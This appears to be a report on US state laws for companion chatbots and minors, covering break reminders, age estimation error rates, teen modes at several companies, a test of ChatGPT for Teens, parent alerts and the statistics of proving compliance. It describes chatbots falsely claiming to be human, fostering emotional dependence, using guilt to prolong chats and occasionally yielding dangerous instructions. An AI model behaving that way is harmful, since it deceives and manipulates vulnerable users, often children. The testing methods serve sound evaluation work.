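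Those few people may be the ones lawmakers have in mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that signs of emotional dependence are more common among heavy users, and cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show potentially heightened attachment. A survey of 404 people described in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* linked longer sessions to problematic use and loneliness. Reminders shown every three hours would therefore mostly reach people who are lonelier than average, the group Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about. They would also miss anyone who becomes dependent by using a chatbot for half an hour every night.

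The three-hour reminder interval will soon be irrelevant for many children in California, because SB 1119's default daily limit will end their use before a timer that restarts each day could go off.

### Testing the reminders

Colorado's draft would give operators some reason to test whether their notices work. In judging the intervals between audio notices for minors, the department would consider whether the operator had tested users' understanding that they are talking to an AI, and "whether the disclosure supports safer decision-making". It would also consider whether the operator made changes after testing. These factors don't apply to the on-screen label. Testing of reminders would otherwise matter only when the department decides whether a service encourages emotional dependence and so falls outside certain exemptions.

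Measuring only whether users understand that they are talking to an AI would be a poor way to judge reminders. An operator whose users resemble those in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment could report that 98% of them understood, but the result would have been the same without any notice. Whether users make safer decisions is harder to measure but much closer to the purpose of the reminders.

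A trial on a live companion app could measure how people respond to AI reminders and break prompts. It should begin with adults in states that don't require interval reminders, so that one group can lawfully receive none. The operator would randomly assign each user to a group the first time a reminder would be due, because including users who never talk that long would hide any effect. One group would see nothing, a second would see an AI notice, a third would see a suggestion to take a break, and a fourth would see the AI notice only once the conversation was less emotional. Each user would stay in the same group for several months. The usual crisis protocol would run throughout, and an independent board could stop the trial.

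The first results, from the minutes after each reminder, would show whether the user left, how soon they returned and how they felt. Longer-term measures already exist. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) asked participants every week about their sadness when conversations ended, comfort in sharing personal thoughts and reliance on the AI. At the end, it told them the servers would shut down and recorded whether they chose to say goodbye. A live app couldn't use that last test honestly, but it could record how many users accept an offer to pause their account for a week.

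By the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm), a trial would need about 1,600 users per group to detect a small change in attachment, a tenth of a standard deviation. Detecting a change in rare harms would take far more users. If 0.15% of users in the group without reminders showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week, the trial would need about 15,600 per group to detect a doubling. Only a large operator could recruit that many people who talk for hours at a time, although a smaller trial could use an hourly reminder. Researchers should commit in advance to reporting results for isolated users separately. If the notice raised these users' distress and didn't change how long they stayed, a permanent label like the one in Colorado's draft would probably be a safer way to give them the same information.

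## Error rates in age estimation and tests of teen-specific behaviour

Hourly notices and break prompts for minors protect only the users an operator treats as minors. Some state laws require them only when the operator already knows a user is under 18, while others require the operator to find out.

### What an operator must know about a user's age

California's SB 243 applies its special duties to a user the operator "knows is a minor". If a fourteen-year-old signs up with a false birth year, the operator owes her nothing extra until it learns her real age, for example through an email from her mother. The operator has to record the ages people give and act on reports, but it doesn't have to look for children. A company that never asks about age therefore has fewer duties than one that does.

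Oregon's act also covers users whom the operator has "reason to believe" are minors. If a user tells the chatbot that she has a ninth-grade biology test tomorrow, a California operator can argue that it didn't know she was a minor because nobody at the company read the message. That argument is weaker in Oregon, although a court would have to decide whether a message in a log counts as reason to believe she is a minor. A careful operator would gather the age signals it already holds from chats and customer support, and switch on the protections for minors when those signals are strong.

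Colorado requires operators to estimate users' ages. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) explained in its July letter to the state that an estimate counts as knowledge of the user's age. An operator can't ignore an estimate that a user is a minor just because the user entered an adult's birth date.

| Law | When the rules for minors apply | What the operator has to build |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (until January 2027) | It knows the user is a minor | A record of stated ages and a way to act on reports |
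| Oregon (from January 2027) | It knows or has reason to believe | The same, plus a way to act on signals it already holds |
| Colorado (from January 2027) | It knows, and its own estimate counts | An age estimator, with testing and a way to correct mistakes |
| New York, second law (from January 2027) | It has not checked that the user is an adult | A restricted version by default, and an age check to leave it |
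| California, SB 1119 (from July 2027) | It determines that the user is a child, or has not determined age | An age check, or a child's protections for everyone |

### Colorado's proposed standards

The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law, since revised, would require age-estimation methods to be "reasonably effective at identifying users under age 18". It would also require operators to test their method and show accuracy "in line with industry standard rates". The draft gives no number, and an overall accuracy figure could mislead, as with suicide classifiers, because minors are a small share of most services' users. Operators should instead report the share of minors they miss and the share of adults they misclassify, preferably by year of age, because it is much easier to tell a twelve-year-old from a forty-year-old than a seventeen-year-old from a nineteen-year-old.

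An operator could not rely on an inconclusive result to decide that a user is an adult. The estimator therefore needs a third outcome, "unresolved". The draft does not expressly require the teen setting for unresolved users, but it is the safest default while the operator seeks better evidence.

Operators would also have to revise their estimates as new signals arrive, including those from conversations. To decide whether an operator had wilfully disregarded a user's age, the department would consider whether the operator had acted on a direct statement of age, recurring talk of high school, activities typical of under-18s, or a user who is consistently the child in stories about parents and children. Most of these signals can mislead. A teacher may often discuss ninth-grade homework, and a thirty-year-old who lives with his parents may talk mostly about arguing with them. An estimator that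 combines several signals should make fewer such mistakes than one that reacts to any single phrase.

The draft would bar operators from relying only on what users say about their age and from making government ID the only option. Operators could collect only the data they need for age assurance and would have to delete it after the minimum time required. These data limits are in tension with using conversational signals to estimate age, because an operator has to analyse adults' conversations too to find the minors.

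FPF had warned the department against a closed list of approved methods. It noted that under federal children's privacy law, most companies use only the officially approved methods of obtaining a parent's consent, even though these go out of date. Colorado's draft instead gives examples, such as matching a live photo to an ID, or a cryptographic proof that reveals only whether someone is a minor. New York's proposed rules for social media set accuracy benchmarks, which are a better measure of results if the people tested resemble the product's users.

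### Where an age estimate comes from

The easiest evidence to collect is account data, such as a stated birth date or the age of an email address. A phone or tablet can also supply an age range. Under a separate Colorado law that FPF describes, the operating system's maker generates this age signal and developers receive it through the app store. The signal reveals little about the user, but a child who borrows her mother's tablet may be classified as an adult.

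Behaviour provides weaker evidence of age, but it is harder to fake for long. Someone who is often active during school hours in the holidays, but never in term time, may be a pupil or a teacher. What users write can reveal more about their age, but analysing it intrudes more on their privacy.

Software can estimate a user's age from their face within seconds, without any account history. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six face-estimation programs and found that the best average error on visa photos had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 a decade earlier. Newer programs are probably more accurate, but an error of that size makes it hard to tell whether a user close to 18 is an adult. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, an average error of 3.1 years means a standard deviation of about 3.9 years, and a user who has just turned 17 would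 appear to be 18 or older about 40% of the time.

Operators can reduce this risk by accepting a face as adult only if it looks well over 18. The program would pass the same seventeen-year-old about 15% of the time with a cutoff of 21, but only 2% of the time with a cutoff of 25. However, the cutoff of 25 would also stop about 78% of people aged 22, who would then have to prove their age another way.

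### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the model uses account age, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics people talk about. A prediction can override the birth date a user gave, and it can change over time, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months may be switched to teen mode.

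An adult wrongly placed in teen mode can stay there or verify their age with Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or, in Italy, possibly both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age prediction. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction "is not perfect", and verification isn't available to every account. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in teen mode who objected more to giving up additional personal data to correct the company's mistake than to the extra step.

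The Decoder, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI's age-estimation system had classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 would get the adult version. The figure became public because of OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode" with erotic content. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed the plan, and the company then postponed it indefinitely. The 12% figure may be out of date, since OpenAI has said it keeps refining the model.

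The 12% figure covers only one kind of error, and neither it nor the complaints TechRadar collected show what share of adults the system misclassifies. An outside test would need many people of known age using their own accounts normally for weeks, because a new account has almost no behaviour to analyse.

### Two thresholds for the same service

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 are under 18. Its estimator gives each account a score, and the service puts accounts that score above a threshold into the teen setting. At the higher of two thresholds, the estimator misses 12% of minors, the rate given in the report about OpenAI. The other three error rates are invented.

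| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of minors missed | 12% | 4% |
| Share of adults misplaced | 5% | 15% |
| Teenagers treated as adults | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| Adults in the teen setting | 45,000 | 135,000 |
| Share of the teen setting who are minors | 66% | 42% |

The lower threshold protects 8,000 more teenagers but wrongly places 90,000 more adults in the teen setting, about eleven for each extra teenager. Adults then make up the majority of people in that setting. If half of the misplaced adults verify their age, 67,500 people will submit a selfie or an ID, compared with 22,500 at the higher threshold.

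Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the teen setting does. An adult wrongly placed in it is harmed little if they lose only romantic role-play and graphic violence, but more if the setting also imposes SB 1119's time limits or an emergency alert that could reach a parent. An operator could apply the mild content limits at the lower threshold and the more intrusive measures only at the higher one.

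### Producing different behaviour for teenagers

Once the system has an age category, engineers can change the chatbot's behaviour in four ways, and a product can combine them.

A separate system prompt with rules for teenagers is the quickest option to change, but those rules compete with a character's instructions, and the model may follow the teen rules less closely in a long conversation.

Developers can also train the rules into the model. The training data would pair each message with two replies, one for adults and one for teens, and a marker for the user's age would determine which applies. If a user writes "be my boyfriend tonight", the model learns to play along with an adult, but to decline kindly and suggest another kind of story to a teen. The data also needs many pairs with identical replies, such as answers to algebra questions, or the model may become too cautious with teenagers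 on every topic. This method should be more robust than a prompt, but it fails if the age marker is wrong.

An operator can apply stricter filters to teenagers without changing the model. The operator runs the same output classifier for all users but blocks replies to teenagers at a lower score. Like other output checks, this works much better for explicit content than for emotional dependence.

The last option is a separate model for teenagers, so that a change made for adults can't accidentally affect teenagers, or the reverse. However, the company must then test two models after every update, and the teen model may fall behind the adult one. An older model could be worse at recognising distress, given how much newer ones have improved.

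OpenAI's help page lists what changes in teen mode but not which of these methods produces the changes. Outside testers have limited need for that information, because teenagers encounter only the resulting behaviour.

### Three companies' designs

OpenAI lets teenagers use its chatbot but gives them a different experience from adults. In December 2025, it added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. Under these principles, the model should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage support from people offline, treat teenagers as neither small children nor adults, and be open about what it can and can't do.

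These principles led to a separate product, ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, from August 18, 2026, says the company automatically places users in this version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the chatbot would avoid romantic language and not imply that it has feelings. The teen version also reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and has no advertising.

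Anthropic limits its own Claude app to adults. According to its December 2025 safeguards report, users must confirm they are 18 or over. If someone says in a conversation that they are younger, a classifier flags it for review, and Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. At the time, the company was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is a minor. In 2024, it began letting other companies build products for minors on its models if they added safeguards, so a teenager may still talk to Claude through another company's app.

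Character.AI took a middle course in October 2025, announcing that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with characters by November 25, with a two-hour daily limit until then. They could keep their accounts and use more structured features, such as making stories and videos. This removes the kind of conversation in which dependence and harmful role-play develop, but lonely teenagers who want a companion can look for an app with weaker safeguards.

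The designs need different amounts of evidence about age. If OpenAI mistakes an adult for a minor, that person gets a more restricted chatbot until they verify their age, whereas with Anthropic they could lose their account and everything in it. That is a good reason for a person to review the case first. Failing to detect a teenager matters most when the adult product has no protections for young people, and an adults-only company may have built fewer of them. Its under-18 users are also the most practised at hiding their age, because anyone who admits it has to leave.

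### Tests with teen accounts

The most extensive outside test of OpenAI's design came seven weeks after the launch. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, used more than 4,000 prompts, some before the new mode was introduced and some after. The institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual role-play, but other protections failed, and some were worse in the new mode than before.

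In the clearest failure, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes how the team made the test progressively easier to pass. A tester posing as a thirteen-year-old first spent 15 minutes talking about hurting herself. On another account, the conversation lasted 30 minutes, and the tester said she needed a plan to end her life. Even an hour of conversation produced no alert. The protections meant to stop ChatGPT from doing pupils' homework also failed.

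Twelve accounts are too few to establish a precise failure rate. If the system sent an alert in one in five such conversations, twelve tests would still produce no alerts about 7% of the time. But a parent who has linked an account would expect far better than one in five when a child talks openly about suicide. The results also don't show which stage failed. The classifier may have missed the messages, a reviewer may have judged them not urgent enough, or the notification may not have gone out. All the failures were on new accounts, so older ones might behave differently.

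Common Sense Media advocates for chatbot regulation as well as testing chatbots. It sponsored a 2025 California bill that would have kept chatbots capable of certain harms away from minors, but the governor vetoed it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it also worked with OpenAI in early 2026 on a ballot measure to regulate chatbots, which both later abandoned. This history is a reason to give more weight to the individual results than to the overall rating, which reflects the institute's own view of how much risk is acceptable.

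The institute's accounts tested the teen mode itself, not whether OpenAI's system finds teenagers who lie about their age. The share of teenagers protected depends on both. If a service places 88% of its teenagers in the teen setting, and a given protection works there 90% of the time, about 79% of its teenagers are protected. A better test would run the same conversations on three kinds of account: one that gives a teenager's age, one that gives an adult's age but talks like a teenager, and one that gives an adult's age and talks like an adult. The first would measure how the teen mode behaves, and the second would measure whether the system detects teenagers who lie about their age. Comparing the first with the third would show whether the teen mode changes anything.

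The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law lists behaviours that test conversations should try to provoke. They include implying that the chatbot is human, claiming a romantic relationship with a minor, encouraging secrecy or withdrawal from parents, claiming to understand the child as nobody else can, and using loneliness or guilt to prolong a chat. The department would consider whether operators had tested their safeguards in realistic scenarios with minors and whether the safeguards still worked after model updates. Brewster and colleagues found that companion apps handled teenagers in crisis much worse than general assistants did, which suggests that small operators have more to fix than OpenAI does.

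### Alerts to parents

The Youth AI Safety Institute points out that a missed alert is especially harmful because a parent who relies on the system may watch less closely. Lowering the alert threshold would catch more cases, but it would also send more parents frightening false alarms, for example when a child quotes a song.

The worked example for suicide classifiers had 1,350 true alarms and 9,985 false ones at its middle threshold. Sending all of them to parents would be indefensible. Suppose reviewers reject 95% of the false alarms and mistakenly reject 10% of the true ones. Parents would then receive 1,215 correct alerts and about 500 mistaken ones, so roughly 71% would be correct. Human review makes alerts far more reliable, but it takes time and requires a stranger to read the child's conversation.

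California lawmakers narrowed the trigger for alerting parents as SB 1119 went through the legislature. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June version would have required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours if an account showed a substantial risk of any "covered harm", including severe emotional harm, financial harm and serious intrusions on privacy. The final act requires a "credible and imminent threat", so there should be fewer alerts and a larger share of them should be correct. This test will also exclude many teenagers who are getting steadily worse but are not in immediate danger.

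A correct alert to a parent can still harm the child. A girl who wants to die because her stepfather abuses her needs help from someone outside the home. SB 1119 lets the operator notify a parent only if the notice would not endanger the child, but the operator can judge this only from what the child has written. If she has mentioned her despair but not the abuse, nothing in the conversation shows that notifying a parent would endanger her. A gay teenager whose parents don't know may face a similar danger, because even an alert without details will prompt them to ask what the conversation was about.

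Teenagers who expect an alert may also say less or go elsewhere, as Bloom and colleagues noted about monitoring in general. None of the tests of teen accounts measured this, since a tester posing as a thirteen-year-old has no reason to hide anything. An operator could compare how often teenagers disclose distress before and after their accounts are linked to a parent's, but a drop could also mean that these families are giving more support.

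Alerts also can't reach the parents of a teenager whose account isn't linked to theirs, and a teenager who has hidden both her age and her chatbot use from her family is unlikely to link it. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature for adults suggests an alternative. A teenager could name an aunt, a coach or a school counsellor in advance, and the reviewer could contact that person if the conversation gave any reason to doubt that home was safe. The operator would have to check that the contact was a responsible adult, since a teenager could name a friend of the same age or the person who is hurting her.

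## The statistics of proving that a chatbot complies

The Youth AI Safety Institute needed only about a dozen accounts to show that ChatGPT's alerts to parents had a serious fault, because no parent received an alert. An operator needs thousands of tests to show that its chatbot almost never breaks a rule, and even then it can't show that a violation is impossible.

### Why the same question gets different answers

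A language model writes a reply one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. Suppose a user asks a character "are you real?", and the model has a 0.2% chance of claiming to be human and otherwise answers honestly. A tester who asks once will almost certainly get the honest answer, but if 1,000 users ask, about two will be told that the character is human.

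*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this 0.2% an elicitation probability, the chance that one fixed message produces a given behaviour. Many messages in the study had an elicitation probability above zero but below 1%. A request for dangerous instructions that a model usually refused sometimes succeeded when repeated often enough.

An operator can turn off the random choice of words, so that identical text nearly always gets an identical reply. This makes tests easier to repeat, but no finite test can cover every conversation, because users can write an unlimited number of different messages and every earlier turn changes the text the model reads.

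### What an operator has to prove under each law

California's SB 243 requires an operator to maintain a crisis-response protocol. The operator can prove compliance mostly with documents and a demonstration that the referral appears. One missed case doesn't show that there is no protocol, though an injured user could argue that an operator isn't maintaining its protocol if it hardly ever works.

Washington requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from claiming to be human, so a court would look at what the operator did as well as at what the chatbot said. An operator with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 might have acted reasonably if it had tested thoroughly and fixed what it found, but might not have if it had never looked for failures.

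Colorado requires technically feasible measures against sexual content for minors and reasonable measures against emotional dependence. Under the August draft from the Colorado Department of Law, the department would judge feasibility by considering whether other companies already use a similar safeguard, whether commercially available technology could substantially reduce the risk, and whether the operator could have substantially altered the service or not released it. A failure rate of 0.5% would be hard to defend if a filter that competitors already use would cut it to 0.05%.

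Connecticut's rule for minors, as Tobey and colleagues describe it, depends on what a chatbot is foreseeably capable of, which makes it the hardest to satisfy with statistics. Even 3,000 good replies can't rule out a capability that a single bad reply would prove. The operator's best defence is probably that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the failure, but that is hard to argue once its own tests have produced one.

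| Law | What the operator has to show | Most useful evidence | What one bad reply proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | It maintains a crisis protocol | The protocol and records of it working | Little by itself |
| Washington | It took reasonable measures | Test results and the fixes that followed | That the measures are imperfect |
| Colorado | It took feasible or reasonable measures, depending on the harm | Tests of alternatives and reasons for rejecting them | Little, unless an available safeguard would have stopped it |
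| Connecticut, minors | The harmful conduct was not a foreseeable capability | A thorough search that found no failures | That the chatbot is capable of it |

California, Washington and Colorado set no maximum failure rate. An operator has to choose its own target and defend it.

### What a clean test shows

If a chatbot breaks a rule in a share p of relevant conversations, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

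(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a chatbot passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 60 clean tests, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 5%. After 300, the bound is 1%, and it takes about 3,000 clean tests to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. Each failure raises the number of tests needed.

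| Failures found | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

The usual formula for a margin of error, 1.96 times the square root of p(1 − p)/n, doesn't work here. When a test finds no failures, it gives a margin of zero, as if the chatbot were perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using such formulas, which rely on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. When failures are very rare, even a few thousand questions may not be enough.

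A test that allows no failures can also reject chatbots that meet the target. If the target is 1 failure in 1,000 conversations, a chatbot that fails in 1 of 3,000 has only a third of the allowed failure rate, but it would still fail at least once in 3,000 tests about 63% of the time. With 10,500 tests and up to five failures allowed, it would pass about 86% of the time.

A chatbot that fails too often can still pass a test by luck. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of answering 3,000 test questions without a failure. If its developer makes 14 changes to the system prompt that don't affect this rate, and repeats the test with new questions after each, the chance of at least one run without a failure is slightly better than even. Operators should therefore report every run. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for the same problem by adjusting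 its results for every comparison made, including those a user might prefer to leave out.

A service with a million relevant conversations a year would still have nearly 1,000 failures if its failure rate were just under 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million tests with no failures.

### Turns, conversations and repeated questions

A small failure rate per turn can add up over a long conversation. If a chatbot breaks a rule in 0.5% of its replies and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in k turns is 1 − 0.995^k. That is about 10% for 20 turns, 26% for 60 and 63% for 200. To keep the chance of a failure over 200 turns to 1%, the operator would need a failure rate of about 1 in 20,000 per turn, which would take about 60,000 turns without a failure to demonstrate.

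Turns in a real conversation aren't independent. The same user is writing, the same character instructions apply, and the model rereads its own earlier replies, so a conversation that has gone wrong once is more likely to go wrong again. Suppose half the replies break the rule in 1% of 200-turn conversations, and the rest have no failures. The average failure rate is still 0.5% per turn, but only 1% of conversations contain a failure, instead of the 63% expected if turns were independent. The users in that 1% get about 100 bad replies each. An operator that reports only the rate per turn doesn't show whether many users got one bad reply or a few users got many.

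A test is also weaker when turns from the same conversation tend to give similar results. Statisticians estimate how many independent observations such a sample is equivalent to by dividing its size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In this formula, m is the number of turns per conversation, and ρ measures how similar the results within a conversation are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The table applies the formula to 3,000 clean turns and gives approximate bounds.

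| How the operator collected 3,000 turns | Upper bound if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 conversations of one turn | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 150 conversations of 20 turns | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% |
| 15 conversations of 200 turns | 0.1% | 2% | 18% |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a similar correction, the clustered standard error, which estimates the dependence from the results. This doesn't help when a test finds no failures, because the results then contain no information about whether failures come in clusters. The safest approach is to test with conversations as long as real ones and count each whole conversation as a single observation.

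Repeated questions cause the same problem. The RAND researchers collected 3,000 answers from each chatbot, but to only 30 questions. Those answers are good evidence of how consistently a chatbot answers those 30 questions, but much weaker evidence of how it answers questions about suicide in general. *evalci* handles this by resampling whole groups of related answers when it calculates the margin of error. In the simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a method that modelled the groups explicitly gave more reliable intervals than the standard formulas.

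### Errors by automated graders

People can't practically read 10,000 test conversations after every update, so operators use another model to grade them. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 contain a violation, and the grader catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. It will flag nine violations and about 100 harmless conversations. The apparent failure rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate of 0.1%.

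In theory, an operator can correct for this by subtracting the grader's false-alarm rate from the apparent failure rate, then dividing by the difference between the grader's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. In the example, this gives the correct rate of 0.1%. But if the operator estimates the false-alarm rate at 1.1% instead of 1%, the corrected failure rate is negative. Having people read all of the roughly 109 flagged conversations is better.

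Missed violations are harder to deal with. Reading 300 of the unflagged conversations and finding no violations would show only that the rate among unflagged conversations is below 1%, which is too imprecise for a target of 1 in 1,000. It is more efficient to plant known violations among the test conversations. If the grader catches all of 60 planted violations, its sensitivity to violations of that kind is probably at least 95%. The operator then needs more tests to make up for what the grader misses, about 3,160 clean ones at 95% sensitivity and 4,300 at 70%.

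The planted violations have to be as subtle as real ones. A grader that catches "I am a human woman" may miss "yes, married eleven years". Where clinicians often disagree about which replies are bad, as they did when they rated ChatGPT's, the measured failure rate depends partly on whose judgement the grader was trained to copy.

### Unrealistic tests and later updates

All these calculations assume that the test conversations are a random sample of the ones users will have. Suppose 95% of real conversations are simple and break a rule 0.02% of the time, while 5% are long role-plays that break it 4% of the time. The overall failure rate is about 0.22%. If the operator tests only simple conversations, there is a 55% chance of finding no violations in 3,000 of them. The operator would then report a rate below 0.1%, and testing more simple conversations wouldn't correct the mistake.

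An operator can reduce the problem by basing its tests on conversations from a trial release. Jones and colleagues note that this doesn't account for changes over time, such as new slang or a sudden rise in the popularity of one type of character. Operators could also report results separately for each kind of conversation, language and age group, so that a good overall average doesn't hide poor results in one of them.

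A test result applies to the version the operator tested. A new model, an edited system prompt or a different filter can change the failure rate, and an operator that rents its model may not control when the supplier updates it. An operator has to test again to get credit under the Colorado draft for safeguards that still work after updates.

Retesting takes many more conversations when failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an update has doubled the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, an operator needs about 23,500 conversations with each version. Detecting a fall in the share of good replies from 90% to 85% takes only about 680 with each version. Operators therefore have good reason to keep a set of unusually difficult conversations, where failures are common enough to count, and run it after every change. This set can give early warning that something has got worse, though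 it can't measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

California's SB 1119 gives operators a reason to run weak tests. An operator must assess the risks before it releases a substantial modification, but it needs a new audit before release only if that assessment shows an increased risk to children. An operator that tests each version on 300 conversations would miss a doubling of the failure rate from 1% to 2% more than four times in five, and could then honestly record that it found no increase.

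### Forecasting failures that testers haven't seen

Jones and colleagues developed a way to estimate failures too rare to appear in a test. They measure each message's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a bad reply, instead of recording only whether it did. Two messages may both have produced clean replies, but if one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a bad one and the other 1 in a billion, the first is much more informative about what will happen at scale.

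The method extrapolates how the probability of a harmful reply to the worst message rises as the number of messages grows. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 messages, the most dangerous 1% start at an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the most dangerous 0.1% at 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk in size from 6 to 4, so the method would divide it by 1.5 for each further tenfold increase in messages. Among 10,000 messages, the worst should have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%. Among 100,000, it should have a probability of about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%, so an ordinary-looking request would produce the harmful reply about once in every 60 tries.

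In the full method, the researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of their rank. They tested it on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using two Claude models and the base versions Anthropic had trained them from. When they used 900 messages to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, from 100 to 1,000 messages, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

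A factor of ten is a wide margin for a legal claim. The forecast also depends on just ten messages, so a different sample can change it substantially. It assumes that users will write the same kinds of messages as the testers did, and Jones and colleagues did not test emotional conversations with companion characters. For an operator, the method is probably most useful as a warning. If the forecast for next year's traffic is bad, a clean test is not enough reason to release the product.

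Tiny probabilities are themselves hard to measure. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided repeated sampling by having the model calculate the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a keyword within it. This method is much harder to apply to a duty such as not fostering dependence, because countless wordings could break that duty.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that fails often. The method then collects the unsafe version's replies and weights each one by how much less likely the real model is to write it. Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 bad replies out of 500, and the real model is 2,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The 100 replies then count as 0.05 of a failure, and 0.05 in 500 is a rate of 1 in 10,000. An operator that sampled 500 replies from the real model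 would see no failure about 95% of the time. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

This method estimates the risk from one message at a time, so an operator would still need a realistic set of messages. It also requires access to the model's internals, which an operator that rents a model usually doesn't have. The model's developer could run the tests and share the results.

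### Records worth keeping

Because compliance with most of these laws depends on the measures an operator takes, the operator's records may matter more in a dispute than any single test score. The Colorado draft would let the department ask for underlying documents, records or a demonstration to check any part of an operator's annual report, and the operator would have 30 days to comply. The draft also gives weight to evidence that the operator tried a safeguard, found its limits and considered alternatives. An operator can't easily reconstruct that history after a complaint.

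The draft report would be much more informative than a count of crisis referrals, because operators would have to state the total number of conversations, the share of referrals that involved real risk, and how they identify and measure cases their protocol missed. The draft defines an evidence-based method as one that researchers have tested for reliability, validity, sensitivity and specificity. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) warns that companies may have to build new measurement and reporting systems before January 1. The August text also appears to contain a mistake, since the first report is due on July 1, 2027 but must cover all of 2027.

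For each version, an operator could keep its test conversations and their results, along with logs of what its classifiers and filters did. It could also record when each complaint arrived, what it found and what it changed. Before each update, it could write a review explaining what might get worse and which tests it repeated. SB 1119 will require some of this documentation. In the risk assessments under the bill, operators must describe their methods and cite the public benchmarks they consulted, and an operator that used only public benchmarks must justify doing so.

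A written safety argument ties these records to a specific claim. For example, an operator might claim that when a teenager asks a character whether it is human, the character falsely says yes in no more than about 1 in 1,000 conversations. It could support this with 7,000 separate test conversations, using its real characters and matching the length of real conversations, in which people confirmed two failures. The operator's grader caught 58 of 60 planted lies, so its sensitivity is probably at least 90%, and 7,000 tests at that sensitivity are equivalent to about 6,300 with a perfect grader. Two failures in 6,300 tests give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000.

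The argument should also include a list of its gaps, perhaps that nobody tested voice chats or chats in Vietnamese, and a list of the changes that would make it out of date. An outsider can then challenge a particular step, for example by asking whether the planted lies were too obvious.

### Audits

SB 1119 will require independent audits of operators that allow children to use their chatbots. An operator must have its first audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first releases a companion chatbot to the public, whichever is later, and another every two years after that. Operators must keep the documents an auditor needs for as long as the chatbot is in use and for five years afterwards.

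The audit mainly covers procedure. According to the text GovBuddy reproduces, the auditor reports whether the operator "has established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with the act. The report must include documentation of how the operator tested its safeguards, but the act doesn't require the auditor to run new tests or measure a failure rate. An operator could follow its policies carefully and still have a chatbot that fails often.

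Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audit until 2032. This exemption probably covers most companion apps, which handled teenagers in crisis much worse than general assistants did. Operators that identify and exclude minors also avoid the audit. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that they only have to check ages and publish a description of how they do it.

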